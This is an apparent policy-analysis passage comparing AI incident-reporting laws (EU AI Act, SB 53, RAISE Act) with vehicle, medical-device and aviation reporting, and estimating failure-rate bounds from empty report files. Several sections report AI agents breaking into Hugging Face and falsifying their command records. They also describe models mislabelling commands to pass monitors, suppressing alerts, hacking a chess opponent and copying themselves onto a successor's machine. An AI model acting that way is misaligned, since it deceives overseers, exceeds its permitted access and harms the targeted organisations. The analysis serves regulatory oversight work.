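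Most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and manufacturers also differ in how likely they are to learn of a crash. A manufacturer whose cars automatically transmit crash data may learn of an airbag deployment almost immediately, while another may never hear of one unless the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. NHTSA warns that the better-informed company may therefore report more crashes, and that the data should not be treated as statistically representative.

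Automatic transmission of crash data does not solve the problem completely. NHTSA found that Tesla had filed many reports several months or more after the crashes, and opened an audit of the company's compliance in August 2025. According to Claims Journal (2025), Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA then asked the company to account for the late reports. Comparisons of manufacturers made during those months would have undercounted Tesla's crashes.

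A 2026 letter from Senator Markey's office points to a more worrying gap, which is that Tesla's automatic system may miss some of the worst crashes because they can destroy the equipment that transmits the data. The order partly guards against this by also requiring Tesla to report crashes it learns about from the police or the news. But someone still has to find out that the driver-assistance system was on, which is difficult if the driver is dead and the car has burned.

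NHTSA has no plans to collect mileage. In May 2026 it wrote that the order is not currently meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates a particular company. This is reasonable for an agency looking for defects, but it means the public has to rely on companies that choose to publish their mileage, and a company with a poor crash rate has little reason to do so.

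### How Waymo calculates a rate

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It divides the crashes in its NHTSA reports by this mileage and compares the resulting crash rate with an estimated rate for human drivers in the same places.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
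| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

Most of the work in comparing Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers goes into calculating the human rates. Waymo starts with police crash records and official estimates of how far people drive. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, describes how the company's researchers match these to the vehicle types, road types and locations of Waymo's own driving. Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. Location makes a large difference. The adjusted human rate for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so comparing Waymo's San Francisco taxis with Phoenix drivers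 would make the taxis look much less safe than they are.

Next, Waymo corrects for injury crashes that people never report to the police. NHTSA researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68. This raises the human rate by almost half, which favors Waymo in the comparison. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

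Waymo does not correct for underreporting when it compares its serious-injury and airbag-deployment crashes with those of human drivers. It has no estimate of how many airbag crashes go unreported, but thinks human drivers' records probably miss more crashes than its own do. If so, these comparisons understate its advantage.

A comparison of crash rates must also count the same thing on both sides. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles. Using the rate of crashes instead would make Waymo's relative crash rate look about 1.8 times as high as it should.

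Waymo's published crash rate also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police records do not list untouched vehicles as part of a crash. This keeps the comparison consistent, but it excludes harm that a Waymo vehicle may contribute to without contact. If a driverless taxi stops suddenly and a cyclist swerves into a van to avoid it, Waymo may have to report the crash to NHTSA, but the published rate will not include it.

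### How much the Waymo figures prove

Waymo recorded no crashes with serious injuries in Atlanta or Los Angeles. If its taxis had crashed as often as human drivers, they would have had about two such crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, with a 15% chance of having none, so the clean record there could easily be luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation in Los Angeles, where they would have had about ten such crashes in 67 million miles, with a chance of having none well below one in 10,000.

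Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths separately, so it combines them with serious injuries. Its figures cover only surface streets, because it has driven few miles on freeways, and come from cities that don't get much snow.

The figures combine all versions of Waymo's software. If last month's update had made the taxis worse at noticing cyclists, an average over 271 million miles would hardly show it, because older versions drove most of those miles. Waymo therefore tests each new version separately before release. It decides whether its system is "safe enough" through a separate safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, and says the crash comparison is not meant to establish this.

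For the comparison, Teoh and colleagues read the written account of each automated-vehicle crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They first removed incidents that happened off public roads, did not involve automation or were not really crashes, such as running over small debris. They judged only 22% of the remaining 736 serious enough to report. Waymo vehicles operating without a driver had 64 of these crashes.

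Over about 50 million miles, this gave Waymo a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Its taxis rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, and other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often. IIHS found that Waymo's overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

The result for San Francisco may be too low. The study compared Waymo's taxis, which operated mostly within the city, with human drivers across a wider area that includes Oakland. Denser areas generally have more crashes per mile, so human drivers in the city itself would probably have had a higher crash rate.

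The study's main weakness is that its authors had to judge each crash's severity from short, often heavily redacted accounts. To be cautious, they included doubtful cases in Waymo's count. They also took Waymo's mileage figures from the company, so an error in those figures would affect both this study and Waymo's own. Two of them had earlier worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such comparisons. Even so, their agreement with Waymo's general result is good evidence for it, because they handled unreported crashes completely differently.

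They also point out that the Waymo vehicle was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, which left fewer people to hurt and could lower the injury count. Waymo answers that its count includes injuries to people outside its vehicles, and that its airbags deploy even when the vehicles are empty. Since crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as crashes with injuries, empty seats probably explain only a small part of the difference.

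A more basic objection is that a vehicle can crash less often than people do and still be unsafe, because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider that average a useful benchmark for judging a vehicle's effect on today's roads, but not a measure of how well a person could drive.

They want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month and place, separately for driving with and without human supervision, and to ban them from redacting entire crash accounts. They add that reading every account by hand will become impossible as fleets grow. Without such changes, researchers can calculate a crash rate for only one company, and only while it keeps publishing its mileage.

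### Reports on AI-enabled medical devices

The FDA's system is much larger. According to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the agency receives more than two million reports a year of suspected deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices of all kinds. It has published them in its MAUDE database since 1999 and is moving the data to a new system in 2026.

Manufacturers must report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, so the duty covers near misses, as the EU's rules for medical devices do. Most reports are due within 30 days, but the manufacturer has five days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

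*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined reports on AI-enabled devices from 2010 to 2023 and matched 823 devices to 943 reports. Manufacturers classified 857 of the reports as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and 2 as deaths. If the FDA had used a harm threshold like the one in most of SB 53, it would have received at most 86 reports in 14 years, or about six a year.

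Two products account for 63% of the reports. A system that identifies bacteria and other microorganisms accounts for 319, and a blood-glucose monitor that works with a phone app accounts for 275. The study states that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure seems too high, because the study's table gives the four most-reported product categories only 82%. Reports about AI-enabled devices may therefore be no more concentrated in a few products than reports about other devices.

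The makers of these two products may be more diligent about reporting, as Babic and colleagues point out, so the products are not necessarily the least safe. A platform that sends heart-monitor data to doctors had only two reports, but in both cases it failed to deliver emergency alerts, and another such failure could kill a patient.

FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns readers not to use the reports to calculate how often problems occur, track changes over time or compare devices. Hospitals and manufacturers fail to report some events and describe others inaccurately, and the database doesn't record how often people use each device. The agency does not treat a report as proof that the device caused the harm.

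The individual reports on AI-enabled devices are often poor. None of the 943 gives the location of the event, and 32% lack its date, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general. Both people who died used the glucose monitor, and each report indicated no connection between the monitor and the death. In another case, a patient received a negative result from software that analyses blood flow to the heart, and later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer filed this as an injury, then found that one of its analysts had made the mistake.

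Even an expert may not be able to tell from a report whether AI was involved. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports on AI-enabled devices. It classified 108 as potentially related to the AI, but 148 contained too little information to decide. Even if all 108 did involve the AI, the true share of AI-related reports could be anywhere from 25% to 60%.

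### AI failures with no place on the form

A report to the FDA describes one event, usually involving one patient, but some of the most important failures of AI cannot be seen in a single patient. Suppose a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 have it. The device is clearly wrong about the group, because about 80 would have the disease if its estimates were accurate. But no single result is clearly a malfunction, since a patient with an 80% chance of having the disease still has a 20% chance of not having it. Each doctor sees a false alarm at worst and has no particular reason to report it.

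Babic and colleagues identify three such problems that a manufacturer currently has no way to report:

- *Concept drift* is a change in the relationship between patients' characteristics and the outcome that the device predicts. This could happen if a hospital takes a triage tool tested on general admissions and uses it in intensive care.
- *Covariate shift* is a change in the patients themselves, for example if the maker trained a diabetes tool on obese younger men and doctors then use it on thinner older men.
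- *Instability* means that the device gives very different results for similar patients. A skin-cancer detector that relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin might wrongly alarm pale patients more often than others.

Manufacturers can select a code for the type of problem, but the codes are too broad to help much. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, which also used MAUDE data, lists 27 main categories. One of them covers all software problems, so a failed login and a model that misses tumours in older women could fall into the same category.

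A useless device may produce no reports. If an AI triage tool's advice is so poor that doctors learn to ignore it, nobody is injured by following it, and the doctors are unlikely to call the manufacturer.

Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report every three months on significant changes to the training data or to the conditions in which people use the device. They would also check whether similar patients receive similar results and how accuracy varies between groups. This seems better suited to AI than asking doctors to notice statistical problems one patient at a time. If manufacturers also had to report how many patients each device had assessed, the FDA would know how much each device is used.

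### Air-crash investigations without a published report

Aviation accidents are much easier to detect, since an airliner crash is hard to miss and international rules provide for an investigation. But investigators often don't publish their findings. Countries publish final reports on only about half of the accidents they investigate under these rules, according to an official of the airline association IATA in Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026). Final reports are generally due within a year, yet China has still not published one on the China Eastern crash of 2022. The head of the Flight Safety Foundation says that investigating bodies usually blame a lack of expert staff, and that some cases are sensitive because someone may have crashed the aircraft deliberately. Without a report, airlines elsewhere don't learn what to change to prevent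 another crash.

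## Which events each law would capture or miss

Unlike with airliner crashes, there is no agreement on which AI failures need investigating, so the same event can be reportable in the EU but not in California, or the reverse. The table below tests eight events against five definitions: the EU's Article 73, the EU's duty on general-purpose models, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act as first signed, and AB 1, the bill that would amend SB 53.

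One of the eight events is real. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an attack that Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, counts among the first of its kind. The other seven are hypothetical and assume that the company knows the facts and that Article 73 already applies in full. In those that involve a general-purpose model, the developer is a large company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice and used more than 10^26 operations in training. The answers for AB 1 follow *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a summary by the bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, and assume that SB 53's wording stays wherever the summary lists no change.

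| Event | Article 73 | EU duty on general-purpose models | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first signed | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide after long chatbot conversations | Not reportable | Reportable | Arguable | Not reportable | Arguable |
| Model weights stolen, nobody injured | Not reportable | Arguable | Not reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Test model breaks into another company (Hugging Face) | Not reportable | Arguable | Arguable | Reportable | Reportable |
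| Model misleads its monitors during ordinary internal work | Not reportable | Not reportable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| Criminals use a model for a large theft | Not reportable | Reportable | Not reportable | Arguable | Not reportable |
| Hiring system discriminates | Reportable | Arguable | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| AI controller causes a power cut | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
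| Wrong advice, harm shows a year later | Not reportable | Arguable | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |

SB 53 does not clearly require a report of any of the eight events. It would require one for a bigger disaster, such as a cyberattack that a model carried out alone and that killed 60 people. New York's amended law and the Illinois law copy its definition, so the same is true of them.

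### The less obvious answers

For four months, a man talks to a general chatbot about killing himself. In the last week it advises him not to tell his family, and he kills himself. Article 73 does not apply, because a general chatbot is not on the list of high-risk systems, but the duty on general-purpose models does. The Code of Practice requires only a reasonable suspicion that the model contributed to the death. The advice not to tell his family is enough for that suspicion, though the developer might argue that he was already ill and could have died anyway. If the chatbot had only failed to suggest a helpline, it would be arguable whether the developer had to report the death.

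In California the death meets SB 53's harm requirement, and the dispute is over "loss of control". The developer would say that the chatbot was answering its user and nobody had lost control of it. The attorney general could reply that the developer had trained it never to give such advice, and that the legislature's analysts used "loss of control" for a game-playing program that drove a boat in circles. The attorney general's argument is weak because it would make almost any harmful answer count as a loss of control.

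The first version of the RAISE Act would have required developers to report the theft of model weights if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, as the theft of a model that can help make a biological weapon would. In the EU, the Code of Practice lists theft of model weights, but the AI Act does not.

Under California's law, the theft of a leading model's weights doesn't count as a catastrophic risk that has materialised, even though the weights may be worth more than $1 billion and the law defines property to include intangible property. The loss must come from the model itself doing something on the law's list, such as carrying out a cyberattack, and in this case the thief caused it.

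Cal OES said that the attack on Hugging Face fell below SB 53's threshold, though the agents' faked transcripts could arguably count as deception under the law. It is unclear whether the EU AI Act would cover the attack, because the Act excludes research done before a model's release. The first version of the RAISE Act covered models that acted without a user's request if this was evidence of increased risk, and agents attacking a real company on their own initiative is fairly good evidence of that. AB 1's author wrote the bill with this attack in mind.

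**Mislabelled commands.** A developer uses a model to write its training software. An engineer discovers that for three weeks the model has been mislabelling some of its commands so that the monitoring program would pass them. Nothing has gone wrong as a result. Similarly, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts.

This is the only one of the eight events that California might require a company to report and the EU clearly would not. It falls outside the EU's definitions because it harmed nobody and breached nobody's security. Under SB 53, the answer depends on whether the deception showed a material increase in catastrophic risk, and therefore on what the model was hiding. AB 1 might make that increase easier to show because, according to Mowshowitz, it would treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors,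 as a catastrophic risk. A model that deceives its monitors while working on its own successor would fit that description much better than one that hides a skipped test.

A gang steals $1.4 billion from a payments company using code written by a model. The gang's members choose the target and approve every step. In the EU, this is probably serious harm to property because the owner cannot use the stolen money at all. The Code's reference to cyberattacks may also cover it.

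SB 53 would not require a developer to report a theft in which a gang used its model and supervised it throughout. If the gang had instead given the model one instruction and left it alone for the weekend, the developer would have had to report. The developer may have only the gang's messages to judge how closely the model was supervised. The first RAISE Act had a category for unauthorised use, but the developer could have argued that a theft directed by humans is poor evidence of what the model would do without them.

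If a hiring tool used by 300 employers marked down applicants with career gaps, and so rejected mothers twice as often as other applicants, the case would be close to one of the European Commission's examples of a large-scale rights infringement. Under Article 73(7) of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), the authority that receives the report must also inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. If the tool runs on a general-purpose model, the model's developer might also have to report, depending on whether the bias came from the model or from the tool maker's scoring rules.

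In a hypothetical power cut, a twelve-person firm sells a controller for electricity networks, trained only on supply and demand data. The controller opens the wrong switches and cuts off 200,000 homes for two hours. No equipment is damaged and nobody is hurt. Article 73 does not require a report because the disruption was reversible. The other four definitions do not cover the incident because they apply only to large general-purpose models.

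The network operator would probably still have to report the outage itself under NIS2.

A woman sends a chatbot a photograph of a mole, and it tells her that the mole is harmless. A year later, a doctor finds a melanoma that has spread. In the EU, the delay alone does not excuse the developer from reporting, because the deadline runs from the day it learns that the model was involved. It is arguable, though, whether the chatbot's answer led to the harm. The American laws would miss this case because a plain mistake fits none of their descriptions of an incident.

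### What the definitions tend to miss

Under a harm threshold, the duty to report can depend on events outside the company's control. Suppose thieves use the same flaw to copy two companies' models. One thief sells the copy to a competitor, and the other uses it to attack a hospital and injures a patient. The companies' security failed in the same way, but only the second has to report the theft to California under SB 53, even though the first model may be resold to someone more dangerous. In its September 2025 analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the reporting system was meant to catch potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes", but for stolen weights it can do so only after someone has been injured.

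In the table, SB 53's harm threshold does not give clearer answers than the first RAISE Act's risk threshold. SB 53 has three arguable answers and the first RAISE Act has two. An injury is easier to establish than a risk, but SB 53 combines injury with "loss of control", which it never defines.

The power cut and the melanoma fall between laws on models and laws on systems. California and New York cover models according to the computing power used to train them, while Article 73 covers systems according to their purpose. The network controller does an important job but is far too small for the model laws, even with AB 1's lower threshold of 10^25 operations. The chatbot is large enough, but nobody sold it for checking moles. If a company had sold the same model as a skin-cancer detector, the mistake would have come under the rules on medical devices, even though the answer and the harm to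 the woman would have been the same.

Only the EU's definitions include violations of rights. The hiring tool's rejections of mothers would not count toward SB 53's threshold, however many there were, because it covers only deaths, injuries, property damage and a narrow kind of deception. American law prohibits much discrimination in hiring, but a prohibition does not by itself require a company to report its violations.

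For internal use, the position is roughly reversed, because SB 53 covers unreleased models and the EU duties may not. A company that used the same deceptive model internally in San Francisco and Paris might have to report it to California but not to the EU. AB 1 would widen the difference. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development.

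Causation is hard to establish for slow and scattered harms, as the melanoma case shows. Suppose the chatbot wrongly reassures 1,000 people who have melanomas. 600 would have put off seeing a doctor anyway, and 400 stay away because of the answer, so the chatbot has delayed 400 diagnoses. But for any one patient, there is only a 40% chance that the answer made the difference. Under the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, the test is whether the harm would probably not have happened without the AI. If the AI Office applied the same test to general-purpose models, one patient at a time, none of the 1,000 cases would meet it. The Code's "reasonable suspicion" standard is lower, and a 40% chance may well satisfy it.

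California's law would not capture these cases even if they were added together. The 400 serious injuries far exceed the threshold of 50, but they did not arise from a single incident, and the model did none of the things on the law's list.

All these answers assume that the company knows what happened, but often it won't. In six of the eight events, the harm occurs outside the developer's own systems. The payments company knows about the missing money, the employers hold the figures on rejected applicants, and a doctor has the record of the melanoma. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. Of the five definitions, only Article 73 comes with a requirement that customers tell the supplier, and the EU has postponed that requirement. Under the others, a developer that never hears of the harm breaks no rule by not reporting it.

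### Gaps the drafters chose

SB 53's drafting history shows that several of its gaps were deliberate. The July 2025 wording, given in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, would have made the stolen weights, the misled monitors and the $1.4 billion theft reportable. It probably would have covered the Hugging Face attack too, because it did not require the faked transcripts to show an increased risk. The enacted law does not clearly capture any of the four. The committee's September analysis attributes the narrowing to "opposition concerns". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that the law became weaker after the technology industry lobbied. According to Pho, eight of California's members of Congress had taken the unusual step of intervening over an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in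 2024.

Lawmakers had been warned about models that hack their way through a test. The September analysis describes a study in which models that were losing at chess tried to hack the opposing program to make it forfeit, and an experiment in which a model due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer meant for its successor. The committee acknowledged that both happened in research settings, but said they raised substantial concerns about what more autonomous systems might do in uncontrolled settings.

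The omission of discrimination was also deliberate, and is easier to defend. The analysis lists bias and privacy violations among the harms AI was already causing, but follows the governor's expert group, which had advised lawmakers to concentrate on risks beyond those already known from older technologies such as search engines. Employers discriminated long before they had AI, and other laws address this. But those laws leave rejected applicants to discover the discrimination themselves, which is very hard when a tool spreads it across 300 employers.

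The EU explicitly left most incidents involving medical devices and already regulated infrastructure to other reporting laws. This avoids duplicate reports, but it splits reports of AI failures among authorities that may not compare them.

SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice. The second definition, in the chapter on whistleblowers, is wider than the one used for reporting. It covers foundation models of any size, and it counts stolen weights if the theft results in death, bodily injury, or "damage to, or loss of, property". This definition helps decide which employees the law protects, but it does not make anything reportable. A security engineer may therefore be protected because her job is to prevent thefts that her employer would not have to report. Lawmakers may have meant to make the protection broader than the reporting duty, or the difference may be a drafting mistake.

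### Gaps they probably did not foresee

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident". Lawmakers evidently expected advances in technology to make the criteria for companies and models outdated, but did not foresee the same problem with the criteria for incidents. In November 2025, ARI had listed the difficulty of updating SB 53 among the law's faults.

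The definition of an incident needed attention first. Newsom ordered a review that included it when SB 53 had been in force for less than nine months. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes the order as a response to alarm over rogue AI and notes that it revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. That bill and the July version of SB 53 would both probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, so people in Sacramento already knew about this kind of event. They seem to have misjudged how soon it would happen and how alarming it could be without injuring anybody.

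The EU AI Act is unclear about accidents during testing because its exclusion for research conflicts with its recital on incidents during development. This looks more like an oversight. If the drafters had imagined a test model breaking into another company, they would probably have resolved the conflict.

The gap around the network controller may have a similar cause. The sector-wide exemption in the Commission's draft works if the company that makes the system also runs the infrastructure, but it does not seem to account for a system made by a separate firm of twelve people. The exemption would not have mattered in the two-hour power cut, but if somebody had died, the firm could have cited the draft as a reason not to report it.

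The evidence is mixed on whether lawmakers deliberately left out scattered harms. California's lawmakers knew about the problem, because they deleted wording that would have made it easier to add losses together. Financial firms in the EU already follow a rule on related incidents, but nothing suggests that anyone considered applying it to AI and rejected the idea.

AB 1 would reverse only the part of the 2025 compromise that narrowed the rule on loss of control, a decision that the events of 2026 made hard to defend. According to its author's summary, the bill would leave the rules on stolen weights and on thefts directed by humans as the September amendments left them, although lawmakers narrowed all three rules at the same time and for the same stated reason.

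## Whether mandated reports could count as evidence of safety

An absence of incident reports is evidence of safety only if somebody knows how much the models ran and how likely a failure was to lead to a report. If Cal OES receives no reports in 2027, a developer may well cite this as evidence that its models are safe, but the claim would be worth little, even under a much wider definition of an incident. *Evidence-grade operating data* are records that show both the amount of use and the likelihood of reporting well enough to put a numerical limit on a failure rate. Safety engineers have long had rules for when a product's history can count as such evidence.

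### What "proven in use" requires

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that protect people, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. It lets engineers accept a component as "proven in use" because of its operating history. According to Omron, which makes industrial control equipment, the component must work under the same conditions as before, the claimed failure rates need a sufficient statistical basis, and failure data must be collected adequately. The 61508 Association's *Technical Guide Proven in Use* (2023) calls the requirements "very demanding". At a minimum, the user needs a formal system for gathering reliability data that separates dangerous failures from safe ones.

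*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) derives similar requirements from probability theory. Somebody must record the product's total time in use, the operating conditions must be typical and stay much the same, the product must not change, and it must be possible to observe and record every failure.

Exposure should be the easiest of these to supply, because a developer that sells access to its models already meters their use to bill for it. But the figures are harder to interpret than a car's mileage, since one agent run may last two minutes and another two days. Nobody has the figures for models that people download and run themselves. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that such models could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next,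 and no developer's figures would include the worm's use of a model.

The need for stable conditions is a much bigger problem. The Ariane 5 rocket reused a guidance subsystem from Ariane 4. Schäbe and Braband assume that the subsystem had worked without error on all 116 Ariane 4 missions. But Ariane 5 accelerated faster horizontally, which crashed both the main and the backup computer on its first flight in 1996. General-purpose models are used in new conditions all the time, for example when a hospital that used an agent to tidy patient files lets it order medicines too.

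Conditions can also change because users get better at using a product. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave several patients massive overdoses. One of its faults appeared only if the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and operators needed practice to type that fast. Some AI users also look for failures on purpose, so a month without a successful attack may only mean that attackers have not yet found a method that works.

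The hardest requirement to meet is that the product stay unchanged. Schäbe and Braband write that fixing a bug usually makes a component a different one. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) applies the rule to machine learning. The software must be identical and have a long record of use, for example a year or more under IEC 61508, which conflicts with improving a model quickly by retraining it. A developer that replaces its model every four months would never accumulate a year of use on one version.

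Discarding the whole record after every change seems wasteful. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose a way to keep part of it. In their example, a self-driving car with a clean winter record starts driving in summer, and an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. On cautious assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure then count as about 120 summer ones. If the car also has 200 clean summer scenarios, the 1,000 winter ones raise confidence from 84% to 90% that it fails less than once per 1,000 scenarios. More winter driving then adds little.

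The car stays the same in this example, and the method does not yet cover software updates. For AI models, it would also be hard to justify 90% confidence that the new version is no worse. A model that lacks the skill to break into Hugging Face will have a clean record for that reason alone, so its record is no evidence of how a more skilful successor will behave.

Aviation deals with short safety records differently. Flight tests before certification might include only about 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million when *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) was published. The paper argues that regulators at first need confidence only in a small fleet's next six months of operation. If those months go well, they support a claim about the following six months with more aircraft. An AI developer could similarly release a model to a few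 customers and then widen access. However, the argument depends on strong evidence from development that the software has no faults, which nobody has for a language model. The developer would also have to build the argument again for each new model.

The last requirement is a record of failures. In a talk called *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin (2016) says that a statistical argument needs detailed logs of operation, no failures and no masked failures. AI failures are easy to mask. A nurse may notice that a triage tool has ranked a patient too low, move the patient up and tell nobody. In the Hugging Face case, some of OpenAI's agents falsified the record of their own commands.

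### What a record with no reports proves

IEC 61508 has an annex on turning operating history into a failure rate. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) find the annex's guidance sparse and sometimes misleading, and Ladkin warns against simply putting numbers into its formulas. The mathematics is short, but its results are reliable only if the assumptions behind it hold.

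Suppose an agent runs n times, each run has the same probability p of a failure, and the runs are independent. The probability of no failures is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%, since any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After one million clean runs, the 95% upper limit is therefore about 3 failures per million runs.

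The result agrees with engineering practice. For the lowest of the standard's four safety levels, Schäbe and Braband give a requirement of 300,000 operating hours without a dangerous failure, which limits the rate to about one per 100,000 hours. They estimate very roughly that the Therac-25 had run flawlessly for 50,000 hours before its first accident. By the same rule, that record was compatible with an average of three accidents in the next 50,000 hours, and six occurred.

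Now suppose that an authority sees only the reports, and that each failure leads to a report with probability c, the capture probability. A run then produces a report with probability cp, and the probability of no reports is (1 − cp)^n. Setting this to 5% gives cp ≈ 3/n, so the limit on the failure rate becomes

p ≈ 3/(cn).

In a hypothetical case, a developer completes one million runs and files no reports. It notices half of all failures, a fifth of those meet the reporting threshold, and it files 80% of the reports it owes. Then c = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 3 per million to 37.5 per million, more than twelve times as high.

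The formula also tells lawmakers where an improvement would do most good. With these figures, it is the threshold.

| Change | Capture probability | Limit on failures per million runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 37.5 |
| The developer files every report it owes | 0.10 | 30 |
| The developer notices every failure | 0.16 | 18.75 |
| The threshold covers 90% of the failures noticed | 0.36 | 8.3 |

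If nothing is known about c, the share of failures that lead to reports, an empty file puts no upper limit on the failure rate. A model that failed in every run could still have an empty file if no more than about three failures in a million led to a report. The authority does not need the exact value of c, because a lower bound is enough. If it could be sure that at least 5% of failures lead to reports, it could put an upper limit of 60 per million on the failure rate.

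An average value of c can mislead, because some failures are much easier to notice than others. Suppose a developer reports 80% of failures that crash a server but only 1% of those that a model conceals. If one million runs produce no reports of either kind, the upper limit on the rate of crashes is 3.75 per million, but the limit for concealed failures, which are probably more worrying, is 300 per million.

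The runs also may not be independent. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. If a million runs come from 2,000 tests, and the agents within a test tend to fail together, counting 2,000 trials is safer than counting a million. A record with no failures would then be consistent with a failure rate as high as about one test in 670.

Operating history is of little use for the rarest and worst events, even with perfect reporting. To show that a model causes a catastrophe less than once in a billion runs, a developer would need three billion clean runs of the same model, or 37.5 billion if c is 0.08. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 itself recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate statistically.

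In 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three intrusions into real organisations. For three events in n logs, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 7.75/n, which here is one intrusion per 18,000 logs. If the search would have caught only half of such intrusions, the limit is one per 9,000. The logs covered more than one model, so neither figure is a limit for any particular model. Nobody could calculate even a combined limit from the statement in California's lawsuit that OpenAI lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times, because the number of tests is missing.

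### When the safer developer files more reports

Incomplete reporting also makes comparisons between companies unreliable. Suppose one developer has 100 failures in a year and notices 80% of them, while a competitor has 200 and notices 10%. If both report everything they notice, the first files 80 reports and the competitor files 20, so ranking them by number of reports would make the competitor look safer. The competitor might look better still in the EU, where the Code of Practice lets a company add similar incidents to an earlier report.

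Trends can mislead in the same way. If the competitor halves its failures to 100 and improves its monitoring enough to notice 60% of them, its reports triple from 20 to 60. If a regulator then opened an investigation or a customer cancelled a contract because of the increase, they would be punishing the company for becoming safer.

### What the current laws supply

None of the main reporting duties on frontier developers comes close to producing evidence-grade data.

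| What is needed | EU duty on general-purpose models | SB 53 | New York's amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | Not in incident reports | Not in incident reports | Not in incident reports, but the new office might require it by rule |
| Near misses | Only as background to a serious incident | Only some cases of deception | Only some cases of deception |
| Information for outsiders | Reports confidential | Reports confidential, with anonymised annual summaries from 2027 | Reports confidential, with anonymised annual summaries from 2028 |
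| A check for missing reports | The AI Office can request information | No power for Cal OES to demand logs | No routine audit |

OpenAI's 80 losses of control allow a rough estimate of how much SB 53's threshold matters. Suppose none of them was reportable, which seems likely because nobody is known to have been hurt. By the 3/n rule, the share of losses of control that meet the threshold is then probably below 3.75%. If a developer noticed half of its failures and filed 80% of the reports it owed, as in the earlier example, c would be at most 0.015. A million runs without a report could then, at best, rule out rates of loss of control above 200 per million.

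California's annual summaries won't help much because they leave out the developers' names. Even if every company published its usage, outsiders couldn't match the incidents to the right company's usage to calculate its incident rate.

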